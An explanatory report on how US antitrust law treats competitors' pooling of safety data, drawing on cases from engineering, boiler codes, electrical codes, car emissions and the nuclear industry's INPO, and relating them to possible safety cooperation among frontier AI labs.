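# How safety data pooling in aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and healthcare has fared under antitrust law, and what frontier AI labs share with those industries

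## What does antitrust law forbid when competitors share safety data?

In safety data pooling, competing companies give incident reports, near misses, inspection results or operating data to a common body, which analyses the material and sends the lessons to every company. Several dangerous industries in the United States do this. The companies that run nuclear reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect their plants and circulate reports of what went wrong. In aviation, airlines, manufacturers and the government plan safety work in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), and airlines feed flight data and crew reports into the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. Chemical companies pool the lessons of accidents in the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), and many also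 follow Responsible Care, their trade association's safety code. In healthcare, doctors judge one another's competence through hospital peer review, and hospitals send error reports to patient safety organizations.

Contact between competitors raises concerns under antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, because companies that know enough about each other's business can stop competing without saying so. The same concern now applies to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) raised the matter in comments to the US antitrust agencies in 2026. It cited a joint safety evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025 on publicly released models only, and an analysis in the journal *Lawfare* suggesting that antitrust concerns may hold back similar work on unreleased models.

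### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main federal rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*. It outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States".

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a company that decides alone to publish its accident reports or delay a product. But courts do not require a signed document. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court found an agreement among makers of cardboard boxes in the Southeast who asked one another for the latest price quoted to a particular customer, and answered such requests because they expected answers in return. The Court found this even though the exchanges were irregular, any company could stop, and the customers themselves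 could often supply the same figures. By that standard, almost any safety data pool is an agreement, since its members contribute on the understanding that others will. The legal argument is therefore about how the agreement affects competition.

Read literally, Section 1 would ban ordinary business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, they presume that some agreements are unreasonable. Once the plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court hears no evidence about whether it did harm or had a good purpose. Price fixing is the central example. Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent in the box makers' case listed others, including dividing up markets and group boycotts.

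Everything else falls under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show harm, such as higher prices or lower output. The defendants may then show a benefit, and the plaintiff may reply that they could have achieved it with less restraint. Better or cheaper products can count as a benefit, but the Supreme Court held in 1978, in a case about professional engineers, that defendants cannot argue that competition itself is unsafe. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under this rule. ICLE calls the process expensive, slow and often unpredictable, which helps explain why a company may avoid an arrangement that its lawyers expect to be lawful.

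The Justice Department can bring antitrust cases as civil suits or criminal charges, and a conviction carries a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors generally keep criminal charges for plain cartels. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports a typical case in which a jury convicted an Oklahoma erosion-control company and two of its staff in August 2026 of fixing prices and rigging bids on public construction contracts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases, and the U.S. Code's *Actions by State attorneys general* lets states sue on behalf of their residents.

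Private lawsuits may be the greatest antitrust risk to a safety pool, and they can proceed even if a sympathetic administration declines to sue. The U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024) lets anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation recover three times the damage, plus the costs of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. Members of an unlawful exchange that cost customers $20 million would face a judgment of $60 million before fees.

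### When an exchange of information is unlawful

Competitors who exchange information can face antitrust liability in two ways. First, the exchange can be evidence of price fixing. If rivals swap price lists and their prices then move together, a jury may infer an agreement that no document records. The per se rule then applies, because the violation proved is price fixing. Second, the exchange can itself be the violation, even without an agreement on price, and in that case the rule of reason applies. *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, draws this distinction.

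Roberta Todd alleged that fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had held down the pay of their professional staff by comparing salaries in great detail. Together the companies earned 80 to 90 percent of the industry's revenue. A consultancy compiled their surveys, and personnel managers met at least three times a year to discuss salaries, including future budgets. The court ruled that Todd's complaint was good enough to proceed, without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. To reach that result, it examined the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, the two factors the Supreme Court had singled out in 1978.

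The danger from market structure is greatest where a few companies sell much the same product to buyers who cannot easily wait or do without. Each company can then follow the others' moves and quickly notice when one deviates. Jobs in an oil company are much less alike than cardboard boxes, but the fourteen companies had matched their posts to a set of benchmark jobs at Chevron and agreed percentage adjustments for the differences. The Second Circuit held that they had in effect made the jobs comparable themselves. Safety pools also put their members' records into common categories. Records of valve failures do not help anyone set a price, but they might if they also contained comparable costs.

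Exchanging prices can be illegal even in a market with many producers. The box market had 51, though the eighteen defendants made about 90 percent of shipments. New producers could enter cheaply, and prices were falling. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against the defendants because they had exchanged current prices to named customers and so kept prices from falling further.

Recent enforcement has focused on the nature of the information, with enforcers seeking to keep current, company-specific figures on price, cost or output from competitors. In 2023 the Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats, a company that collected price, output and cost data from the accounting systems of competing meat processors and sent them detailed reports of it. The Justice Department filed a proposed settlement in May 2026, which needs court approval. It would end the sales reports and any production,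 cost or labour figures for a single company or plant. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the remaining data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, that figures reflecting a production decision would have to concern a decision made at least 90 days earlier, and that Agri Stats could not rank the processors.

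Sharing data through a third party can still break antitrust law. Todd's case involved a consultancy, and in July 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia revived a suit against Atlantic City hotels. According to the complaint, the hotels gave current private prices and occupancy figures to one pricing platform and mostly followed its recommendations. Sharing older, anonymous data reduces the legal risk, though perhaps less than it once did. *Searching for Safe Harbor* (Amato, Baker and Kim, 2023) reports the view of Doha Mekki, then a senior Justice Department official, that modern algorithms can infer a competitor's strategy from old, aggregated data.

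### A near-miss report with two lines added

Suppose four companies make chlorine for the same region. A gasket fails at one plant, but a worker closes a valve in time and nobody is hurt. The company tells the body that pools their safety data the gasket's material and age, the pressure it was under, which alarm failed to sound, and what inspection would have caught the fault. The other three companies check their own gaskets, but they have learned nothing that would help them decide what to charge or how much to make.

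Now the engineer who writes the report adds, for completeness, that the repair will cost $8 million and that the unit will restart on 1 June. The plant supplies 30 percent of the region's chlorine. Its rivals now know that this supply will be missing until June, so until then each can raise its prices with much less fear of losing customers. The repair cost also helps them guess whether the damaged company can afford to win its customers back with low prices.

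One such report would not automatically break the law. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff would still have to show an effect on competition, though this would be much easier if such reports were routine. Still, the pool can leave out the two lines without losing any of the lesson about the gasket. De-identification, the removal of details that would show which company or person a record came from, would work less well here because the region has only four plants and everyone in the trade knows which one is down.

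### From pooling data to limiting output

Pooling incident data, with the commercial details removed, is the least risky thing that competitors do together in the name of safety.

Writing common standards carries more risk. A shared test for pressure valves can save money and let buyers compare products, but it can also keep a rival's cheaper design off the market if the companies on the committee write the test around their own designs. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts, one expert warned of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications" but thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation might deal with AI safety under existing law.

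The risk rises again when a group punishes or excludes a company, for instance by expelling it from the pool, withdrawing a certificate that its customers demand, or agreeing not to deal with it. Such actions can count as group boycotts. Later decisions have narrowed the per se rule for boycotts, mainly to groups that have market power or control something a competitor needs to compete. An effective safety body may well fit that description. This is awkward for its organisers, because the most careless company has little reason to listen if losing its membership would do it no harm.

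Agreements to limit output or innovation are the most dangerous, because companies that jointly decide to make less, launch later or leave out a feature have stopped competing on those things. Greenberg Traurig's *Managing DOJ & FTC Scrutiny Of Trade Association Activity For Anticompetitive Overreach* (2025), another law firm's guide, reports that Dina Kallay of the Justice Department warned in July 2025 against "product fixing", meaning agreements between competitors on the features, variety or design of what they sell. A month later, after an investigation into their joint response to California's emissions rules, truck manufacturers promised the FTC not to make future agreements on supply or emissions. An agreement between AI labs to hold back their next models would limit output and innovation even if every lab sincerely believed the delay was necessary, whereas circulating a report on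 why a model misbehaved is pooling.

### Immunity, lawful design, confidentiality and silence

An industry that has pooled safety data for decades without being sued may have much weaker protection than an exemption from antitrust law.

Antitrust immunity protects a defendant from some or all antitrust claims, even if the conduct harmed competition. It is rare, and it comes from an act of Congress or a court doctrine. One such doctrine, state action immunity, covers private conduct that a US state has clearly authorised and actively supervises.

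Organisers can design a data pool to comply with antitrust law. They keep prices, costs and production plans out of the pool, delay the release of sensitive data and leave each member free to decide how to act on the lessons, so that a court would find no unreasonable restraint. This design does not bar lawsuits, and members who are sued must pay to defend themselves, but they should win.

Confidentiality protection keeps submitted safety data from the public, regulators or litigants so that people will report their mistakes. It may deprive an antitrust plaintiff of some evidence, but it doesn't bar the claim. Secrecy can also count against the members. When the Justice Department announced the Agri Stats settlement, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its Antitrust Division, called it "a significant red flag" when companies share with their closest competitors what they hide from the rest of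 the market. That objection is weak against a report on a cracked pipe, which wouldn't help a customer judge what to pay, but it would be much stronger against a confidential report that contained a restart date.

Absence of enforcement means only that nobody has brought a case. Agri Stats had long operated without a federal challenge, even though, by the department's account, its exchange had harmed competition for decades. The challenge came after priorities changed. WilmerHale notes that a trial would have been the first in decades in which federal enforcers focused on information exchange.

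### Business review letters and the withdrawn guidance

Companies that want more certainty before they start can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Operators of nuclear plants have obtained such letters. According to *What Is A Business Review?*, the department asks companies that plan to exchange information who will take part, how recent and specific the data will be, how similar their products are, and what safeguards will prevent companies from seeing one another's figures. It also asks for a sample of the data. If applicants supply all of this at the start, the department aims to answer within 60 to 90 days, though it does not promise to.

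A favourable letter typically says that the department has "no present intention" of challenging the plan. This is less than approval, because the department has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). According to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026), a letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and the department may reconsider if the facts change. The department issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, let the programme lapse, and reopened it on 8 July 2026.

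Published guidance used to make many such requests unnecessary. The Justice Department withdrew its "safety zones" for exchanges of information in February 2023, and the FTC did the same in July. In December 2024 both agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026 and were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No replacement had appeared by mid-November.

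The safety zones covered exchanges managed by a third party, in which the data was more than three months old and each figure combined data from at least five companies, none supplying more than a quarter of it. The 2000 guidelines added a general safe harbour for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. Neither gave companies immunity, only an indication of what the agencies were unlikely to challenge. Lawyers still use the old conditions as a starting point for designing an exchange, as Greenberg Traurig recommends, but the government no longer offers any assurance to companies that meet them. The agencies have not committed themselves on AI. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a senior US official's view that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

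## When has cooperation on safety or pollution broken antitrust law?

Competitors have more than once defended an agreement in American courts by arguing that it protected the public from danger, and they lost even though their concern was sincere. In one case the jury accepted that a manufacturer partly believed its rival's product was unsafe, but still found the manufacturer liable.

### A ban on bidding, defended as public safety

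The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers, and its code of ethics forbade members to compete by quoting prices. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing the fee. If they couldn't agree on one, the client could approach another engineer, but could not compare prices from several. If a client insisted on seeing prices first, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and, if that failed, give up the job.

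The government sued in 1972. The society argued that careful design is slow and expensive, so engineers who competed on price would do less of it and specify cruder structures that cost more to build. It also argued that always awarding contracts to the lowest bidder would endanger the public. The trial court struck down the rule without deciding whether these claims were true. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the trial court should have examined them, and held that this was unnecessary.

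Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason allows only arguments about competition. Congress decides whether competition is good for the public in a particular trade, and it has exempted some businesses by statute, such as farm cooperatives and insurance. Stevens reasoned that the ban could protect the public only by keeping fees higher than bidding would have left them, so by defending it on those grounds the society had admitted the harm. The same defence could also be made for cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts, which can all cause serious harm if they are badly made, and he wrote that exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

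An engineer may still refuse to quote a price before understanding the job, and a customer may still decide that quality matters more than price. The society broke antitrust law by making that decision for every customer in the market. In a footnote, the Court added that lower courts had upheld some safety-related restrictions on how products are sold, provided that the restrictions did not harm competition and the seller's main purpose was to protect the public or avoid liability. A safety purpose can therefore help explain a restriction that does not harm competition, but a court will not weigh safety benefits against competitive harm.

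The engineers' argument closely resembles the common argument that AI labs racing one another will spend too little on safety. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, notes the resemblance and looks for a way around the ruling. O'Keefe proposes that AI engineers, acting through a professional body rather than their employers, adopt an ethical rule against building unsafe systems. The proposal is based on a 1999 case in which the Supreme Court called for a full rule-of-reason analysis of a dental association's limits on advertising. Patients cannot easily judge dental work, so a rule against misleading advertisements might have helped them choose. Similarly, AI engineers know more than their clients about whether a system is safe.

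O'Keefe claims only that a court might weigh such a rule instead of condemning it outright, and even this claim has weak points. The benefit must go to the customers who buy the AI, as O'Keefe acknowledges, so a court would not count the danger to everybody else, which is what worries most supporters of such a rule. The rule also must not directly limit output. A court could easily see a promise not to build certain systems as such a limit, although O'Keefe argues that engineers who refuse to build a thing at all do not raise its price for their own profit. A precedent from medicine is also discouraging. The American Medical Association told its members not to work with chiropractors because it considered their methods unscientific. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that the rule of reason should apply, as O'Keefe would want for AI engineers, but the association then lost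 under that standard.

### Safety approval turned against a rival

The engineers' society restrained its own members. In other cases, companies used a safety test or a technical code to keep someone else's product off the market.

A company called Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. The company submitted its burner twice and never got the seal. It sued, alleging that competing manufacturers influenced the tests and that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas to any burner without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the suit because the company had not alleged harm to the public at large, such as an appreciable fall in the sale of burners.

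The U.S. Supreme Court revived the company's lawsuit in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961). It held that the Sherman Act forbids a joint refusal to supply gas for a company's burners, since people will not buy a burner they cannot get gas for, however good it is. The Court ruled only on the company's allegations and did not find that anyone had rigged the tests. The refusal to supply gas was the decisive allegation, because withholding a seal that customers could ignore would have done the company much less damage.

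The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) did not depend on such a refusal. The society, known as ASME, is a non-profit that publishes technical codes, and 46 states had adopted its boiler code. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, since a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a newer competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a device that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that surging water would not trigger it too soon.

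John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. As usual, ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. It went out on ASME's stationery, signed by an employee who had not checked it. The reply warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay, though an installer could prevent this by mounting the device higher.

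McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, ASME investigated, didn't find James's part in the original letter, and commended him for being forthright. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued that year, and before the trial it sold everything it owned for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit.

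The companies linked to James and Hardin settled, which left ASME as the only defendant. ASME argued that it should not be liable unless it had approved the scheme or its agents had meant to benefit it. The Court disagreed, because the letter did its damage through ASME's reputation and only ASME could introduce safeguards against such abuse throughout the organisation. Holding the society liable only for schemes it had approved would also encourage it to know as little as possible about its own committees. This may be the most worrying of the older cases for the organisers of a safety pool, because the non-profit body was liable for what a few volunteers had done.

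Unlike James and Hardin, who hid what they were doing, the steel companies in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) acted openly and broke no rule of the association they used. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law with little change. The code allowed builders to run wires through steel tubing. In 1980 a maker of plastic tubing asked the association to allow its product as well, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

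Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel tubing, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied brought 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and its leaders directed the voters by walkie-talkie and hand signals. Few of the recruits had the documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

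Scientists had grounds for concern that plastic tubing might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the jury found that Allied had acted at least partly on a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had subverted the association's process, harmed competition, and had less restrictive ways to express its opposition. The jury awarded $3.8 million in damages, which were tripled by law to $11.4 million. The association later approved plastic tubing for buildings of less than three stories in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987.

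Before the Supreme Court, Allied relied on an antitrust immunity that lets competitors lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals. Allied argued that packing the meeting was a form of lobbying because governments routinely adopted the code. The Court rejected this argument 7–2 because no government had given the association official authority and some of those who voted stood to profit from the result. The dissenters objected that the ruling would expose people who help write safety codes to antitrust suits.

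The majority also said that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and the procedures keep members with a financial interest from biasing the result. Allied could still lawfully present accurate evidence about toxic fumes to an impartial panel, or lobby governments directly.

### Car makers and cleaner exhausts

The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the federal government had encouraged the car makers to work together on devices to reduce air pollution. The department alleged that since 1953 they had used this cooperation to hold the devices back.

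The companies had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on pollution controls. In theory this would spread a good invention quickly, but it also weakened the incentive to develop one, since a company that found a better device would gain no lead over the others. The department alleged that the companies had also agreed to install new devices only on a common date and to judge outsiders' patents jointly, which would have left an outside inventor with one buyer instead of several.

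No court decided whether this was true. The companies settled in October 1969 by accepting a consent decree (a court order agreed between the parties), without admitting anything. In later private litigation, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the judge noted in a 1973 opinion that the plaintiffs were not trying to prove any specific delay. The case is therefore good evidence of what the government will challenge, but it does little to show that joint research made American air dirtier.

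The decree is a more useful guide to which kinds of cooperation are lawful. Its 1982 version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment*, barred the companies from agreeing to delay installing pollution controls or to restrain one another's decisions about when to install them. It also barred them from agreeing to withhold their individual views from regulators, but it allowed joint research that was otherwise lawful.

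More than fifty years after the American complaint, the European Commission reached a formal finding on similar conduct. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Using more fluid cleans the exhaust better, but the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills, and buyers dislike both. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss the technology. They agreed on tank sizes, how far a car should go between refills, and a common estimate of how much fluid it would use. The Commission concluded that the companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, and that each had assured the others it would not try to.

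In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. All three admitted their part. The EU treaty expressly forbids limiting technical development, but the Commission had never before punished a cartel for that alone, with no accusation of price fixing, so it reduced the fines. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, quality standards for the fluid, and joint development of the software that controls the dose.

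American and European enforcers thus took much the same position. Car makers may work together to develop cleaner exhaust systems, but each must decide for itself how clean to make its cars and how soon. A 2026 lawsuit about AI development also concerns an alleged slowdown.

### Does sharing incident reports carry the same risk?

In each of these cases, competitors shut out a rival, people with a stake in the result controlled a safety standard, or companies agreed not to outdo one another. The same is true of *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), in which doctors used hospital peer review against a competing surgeon.

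A chlorine producer's report on a failed gasket has none of these features. It doesn't keep any product off the market or set a standard, and every company that reads it can still buy better gaskets than its competitors. These cases are therefore a weak argument against safety pooling as such, though they carry more weight when a pool does more than pass on reports.

If a pool collects reports of twenty failures in one make of valve, it will want to warn its members. The warning may save lives, but it may also ruin the manufacturer, much as one unofficial letter damaged Hydrolevel. The pool repeats ASME's mistake if it lets an employee of a competing valve maker draft the warning and nobody else checks the evidence. It could reduce the risk and still warn its members by using independent reviewers and giving the manufacturer a chance to reply.

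Plans are also riskier to share than past events. A useful incident report naturally ends with what the company will do about the fault and when. If every company learns that none of the others will fix it before the next model year, each can wait without losing customers to a safer product. The German engineers' discussions of tank sizes gave their employers that kind of assurance. The pool can leave out repair dates, as it does restart dates, but this is harder when the repair is itself a feature that customers pay for.

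The law on sharing technical secrets is less settled. The 1969 decree barred the American car makers from sharing confidential information about their emission technology, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The 1982 version of the decree no longer contained this ban. Such sharing is not necessarily illegal for others, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in the engineers' case that a court order against a particular group of companies may prohibit more than the law does.

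Agreements to keep safety information from customers are legally riskier. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers checking whether treatment was necessary. As O'Keefe recounts, the dentists said they were protecting the quality of care, and the Court rejected this defence for the same reason it had rejected the engineers'. A safety pool can reasonably forbid members to publish one another's reports, but a rule against telling their own customers about their own failures would be much harder to defend, because customers could no longer choose the most open company.

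## How does INPO pool nuclear safety information, and why has antitrust law left it alone?

The members of INPO, the nuclear operators' safety institute, have pooled data for more than forty-five years. They also inspect and grade one another's plants, and INPO can suspend a company that ignores its findings. No court appears to have considered whether any of this breaks antitrust law.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

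In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water when it held too little, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had recognized the danger, but no clear warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

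President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It concluded that obeying federal regulations was not enough and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, quotes those words in its review *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

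The utilities founded INPO that same year as a non-profit company. Membership is voluntary, but every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Members pay dues based on how many plants and reactors they have, and their chief executives fill most of the seats on the board. INPO has about 300 staff of its own and borrows about 60 more from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive.

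### Inspections and ratings

About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people led by INPO staff visits each plant. The team includes reactor operators and other specialists from competing or neighbouring utilities. They watch crews handle emergencies in a simulator and examine maintenance, engineering, chemistry and radiation protection. They judge the plant against objectives that INPO wrote with the industry and that are often stricter than federal regulations. The plant's owner receives a written report and must respond with specific commitments, and the next team checks whether it kept them. In 2006 the utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind.

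INPO also rates each plant from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a substantially reduced safety margin. The practice grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, and INPO's team tells the chief executive the rating privately at the end of the visit. Executives who attended INPO's annual meetings in its early decades have said that its president also showed the assembled chief executives every utility's rating by name, so those with poor ratings had to face peers with good ones. INPO shared the detailed report only with the plant's owner.

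The inspections don't catch everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The owner had missed or explained away the signs for years. INPO later called this a defining moment for the industry and had every American plant study it.

### Event reports and operating data

Between inspections, plants report their failures and near misses to INPO. By 2007 they were sending in more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 per plant, usually within 50 days of the event. INPO's analysts write up those with lessons for other plants. Members must evaluate and act on the recommendations in the most important write-ups, and inspection teams check that they did. When one plant found damage inside an emergency diesel generator that could have disabled it, other plants were able to inspect their own generators before any failed.

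INPO leaves out much of the information that would worry an antitrust lawyer. Its members consider personal information and "appropriate cost and power marketing data" unsuitable for sharing, and they may not use what they learn to gain a commercial advantage. INPO's system would probably exclude the repair cost given in the chlorine maker's near-miss report.

Its members do share figures on output. Each plant regularly reports how much of the time it was able to generate power and how much production it lost to breakdowns, and a company can compare its plants with the rest of the industry. The system also alerts all users at once when something unusual happens at a plant. Engineers need this information because an unplanned shutdown is often the first sign of a safety problem. But the proposed settlement with Agri Stats would keep competing meat processors from seeing production figures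 for a single plant. Whether such figures are harmless depends on what the recipients could do with them.

### Training and insurance

INPO also runs the system that accredits training programmes for reactor operators, technicians and engineers. Five members of an independent board decide each case, and no more than two may come from utilities, so the industry cannot outvote the outsiders. In 2006 the board renewed 148 of the 160 programmes before it and put the other twelve, at two plants, on probation. A decision by this board is closer to the impartial procedure that the Supreme Court wanted in the plastic tubing case than a vote by the companies would be.

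INPO's opinions have financial consequences for utilities through insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities set up, covers damage to the plants and part of the cost of buying replacement electricity when a plant is out of action. Its members have authorised it to read INPO's inspection reports at INPO's office. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), insurers use INPO's practices in deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. In 1991 the separate insurers that cover harm to the public did not receive the reports.

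### The federal regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors, and can shut them down or fine their owners. INPO has none of these legal powers. In 1990 two members of Congress asked whether the NRC was letting the industry's own inspectors do its job.

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. Since August 1990 the NRC had required its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's reports to check that the owner had told the NRC about any significant problem INPO had found. The inspectors were not allowed to take copies of the reports or base enforcement on them.

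The two bodies were less separate in other ways. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten in the previous year to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work. In about twelve cases over two years, NRC staff also decided not to send the industry a safety notice because INPO had already sent one. One of these notices would have concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. INPO's notices, unlike the NRC's, are not public, so only the companies received these warnings. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its own notices even when INPO had already sent one. The public could still learn about many individual events, because plant owners must report them to the NRC, which publishes the reports.

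The NRC openly relies on INPO in regulating training, accepting INPO's accreditation as a way of meeting its own training rule. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh worked at INPO on loan from a utility before joining the commission, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), so he was not judging it as an outsider.

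### *Critical Mass* and the secrecy of INPO's reports

INPO gives the NRC its reports on the condition that the NRC does not publish them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for INPO's event reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts confidential commercial information.

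Courts then treated information as confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get similar information in the future, or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. Utilities without competitors would have struggled to prove competitive harm. In 1990 the trial court ruled for the NRC on a different ground, finding that the agency would work less effectively if it could not keep its promise to INPO.

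The full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the result in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), but applied a simpler rule. Information that a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. Critical Mass objected that the NRC could have ordered INPO to hand over the reports, which would have triggered the stricter test. The court answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers to maximize disclosure. In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm requirement for information that companies were required to submit, too.

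This confidentiality protection stops people from obtaining INPO's reports through the NRC, but a judge in an antitrust case could still order a utility to produce its copies. The appeals court did not consider whether the utilities were entitled to exchange the reports.

INPO has defended its secrecy by arguing that utilities would be less candid if their shortcomings became public, and would aim only to meet the rules instead of exceeding them. This is plausible, since the reports criticise plants for falling short of excellence even when they are legally safe. But the members' confidentiality rule also keeps those criticisms from the utilities' customers, and the Indiana dentists lost their case over an agreement to withhold information from the people paying the bills. The utilities' rule was safer under antitrust law because most of their customers could not choose another supplier.

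### Shared reputation

Companies usually have good reasons to hide their mistakes from one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's history of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, describes the surprising success of the industry's self-regulation. The title refers to the nuclear companies' shared reputation, which made this success possible. An accident at the worst-run plant can ruin the owner of the best-run one.

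Events have borne this out. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes at plants across the country, including many with good records. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan ended hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to close its reactors. American utilities also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

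A company therefore gains when other owners learn from its mistakes. This explains why it would share a report on a faulty generator, but not why it would spend money to fix its own equipment, since each owner would still prefer that the others pay to protect the industry's reputation. The inspections, the ratings and the insurer's interest in them address this problem by making it unpleasant and expensive to fall behind.

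Shared reputation also gives the companies a common reason to keep bad news from the public. It makes them candid with one another but not necessarily with outsiders, so it cannot replace a regulator that publishes its findings.

### No exemption, and no known case

No statute appears to exempt INPO from antitrust law, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 states that nothing in it relieves anyone of the antitrust laws. For decades the government also reviewed the competitive effects of proposed nuclear plants before licensing them. These reviews mostly concerned the danger that a large utility would use its plant to put smaller utilities at a disadvantage, not cooperation on safety. The NRC's staff under Callan (1997) wrote a standard plan for the reviews, and Congress ended them for new applications in 2005.

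Regulation did not give the utilities general immunity from antitrust law either. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled against Otter Tail, a federally regulated power company that had refused to supply or carry electricity for towns that wanted to run their own systems. Three years later the Court let a shopkeeper sue Detroit Edison for giving away light bulbs, although Michigan's regulators had approved the program. INPO would find it even harder to claim state action immunity, because no state set it up or supervises it.

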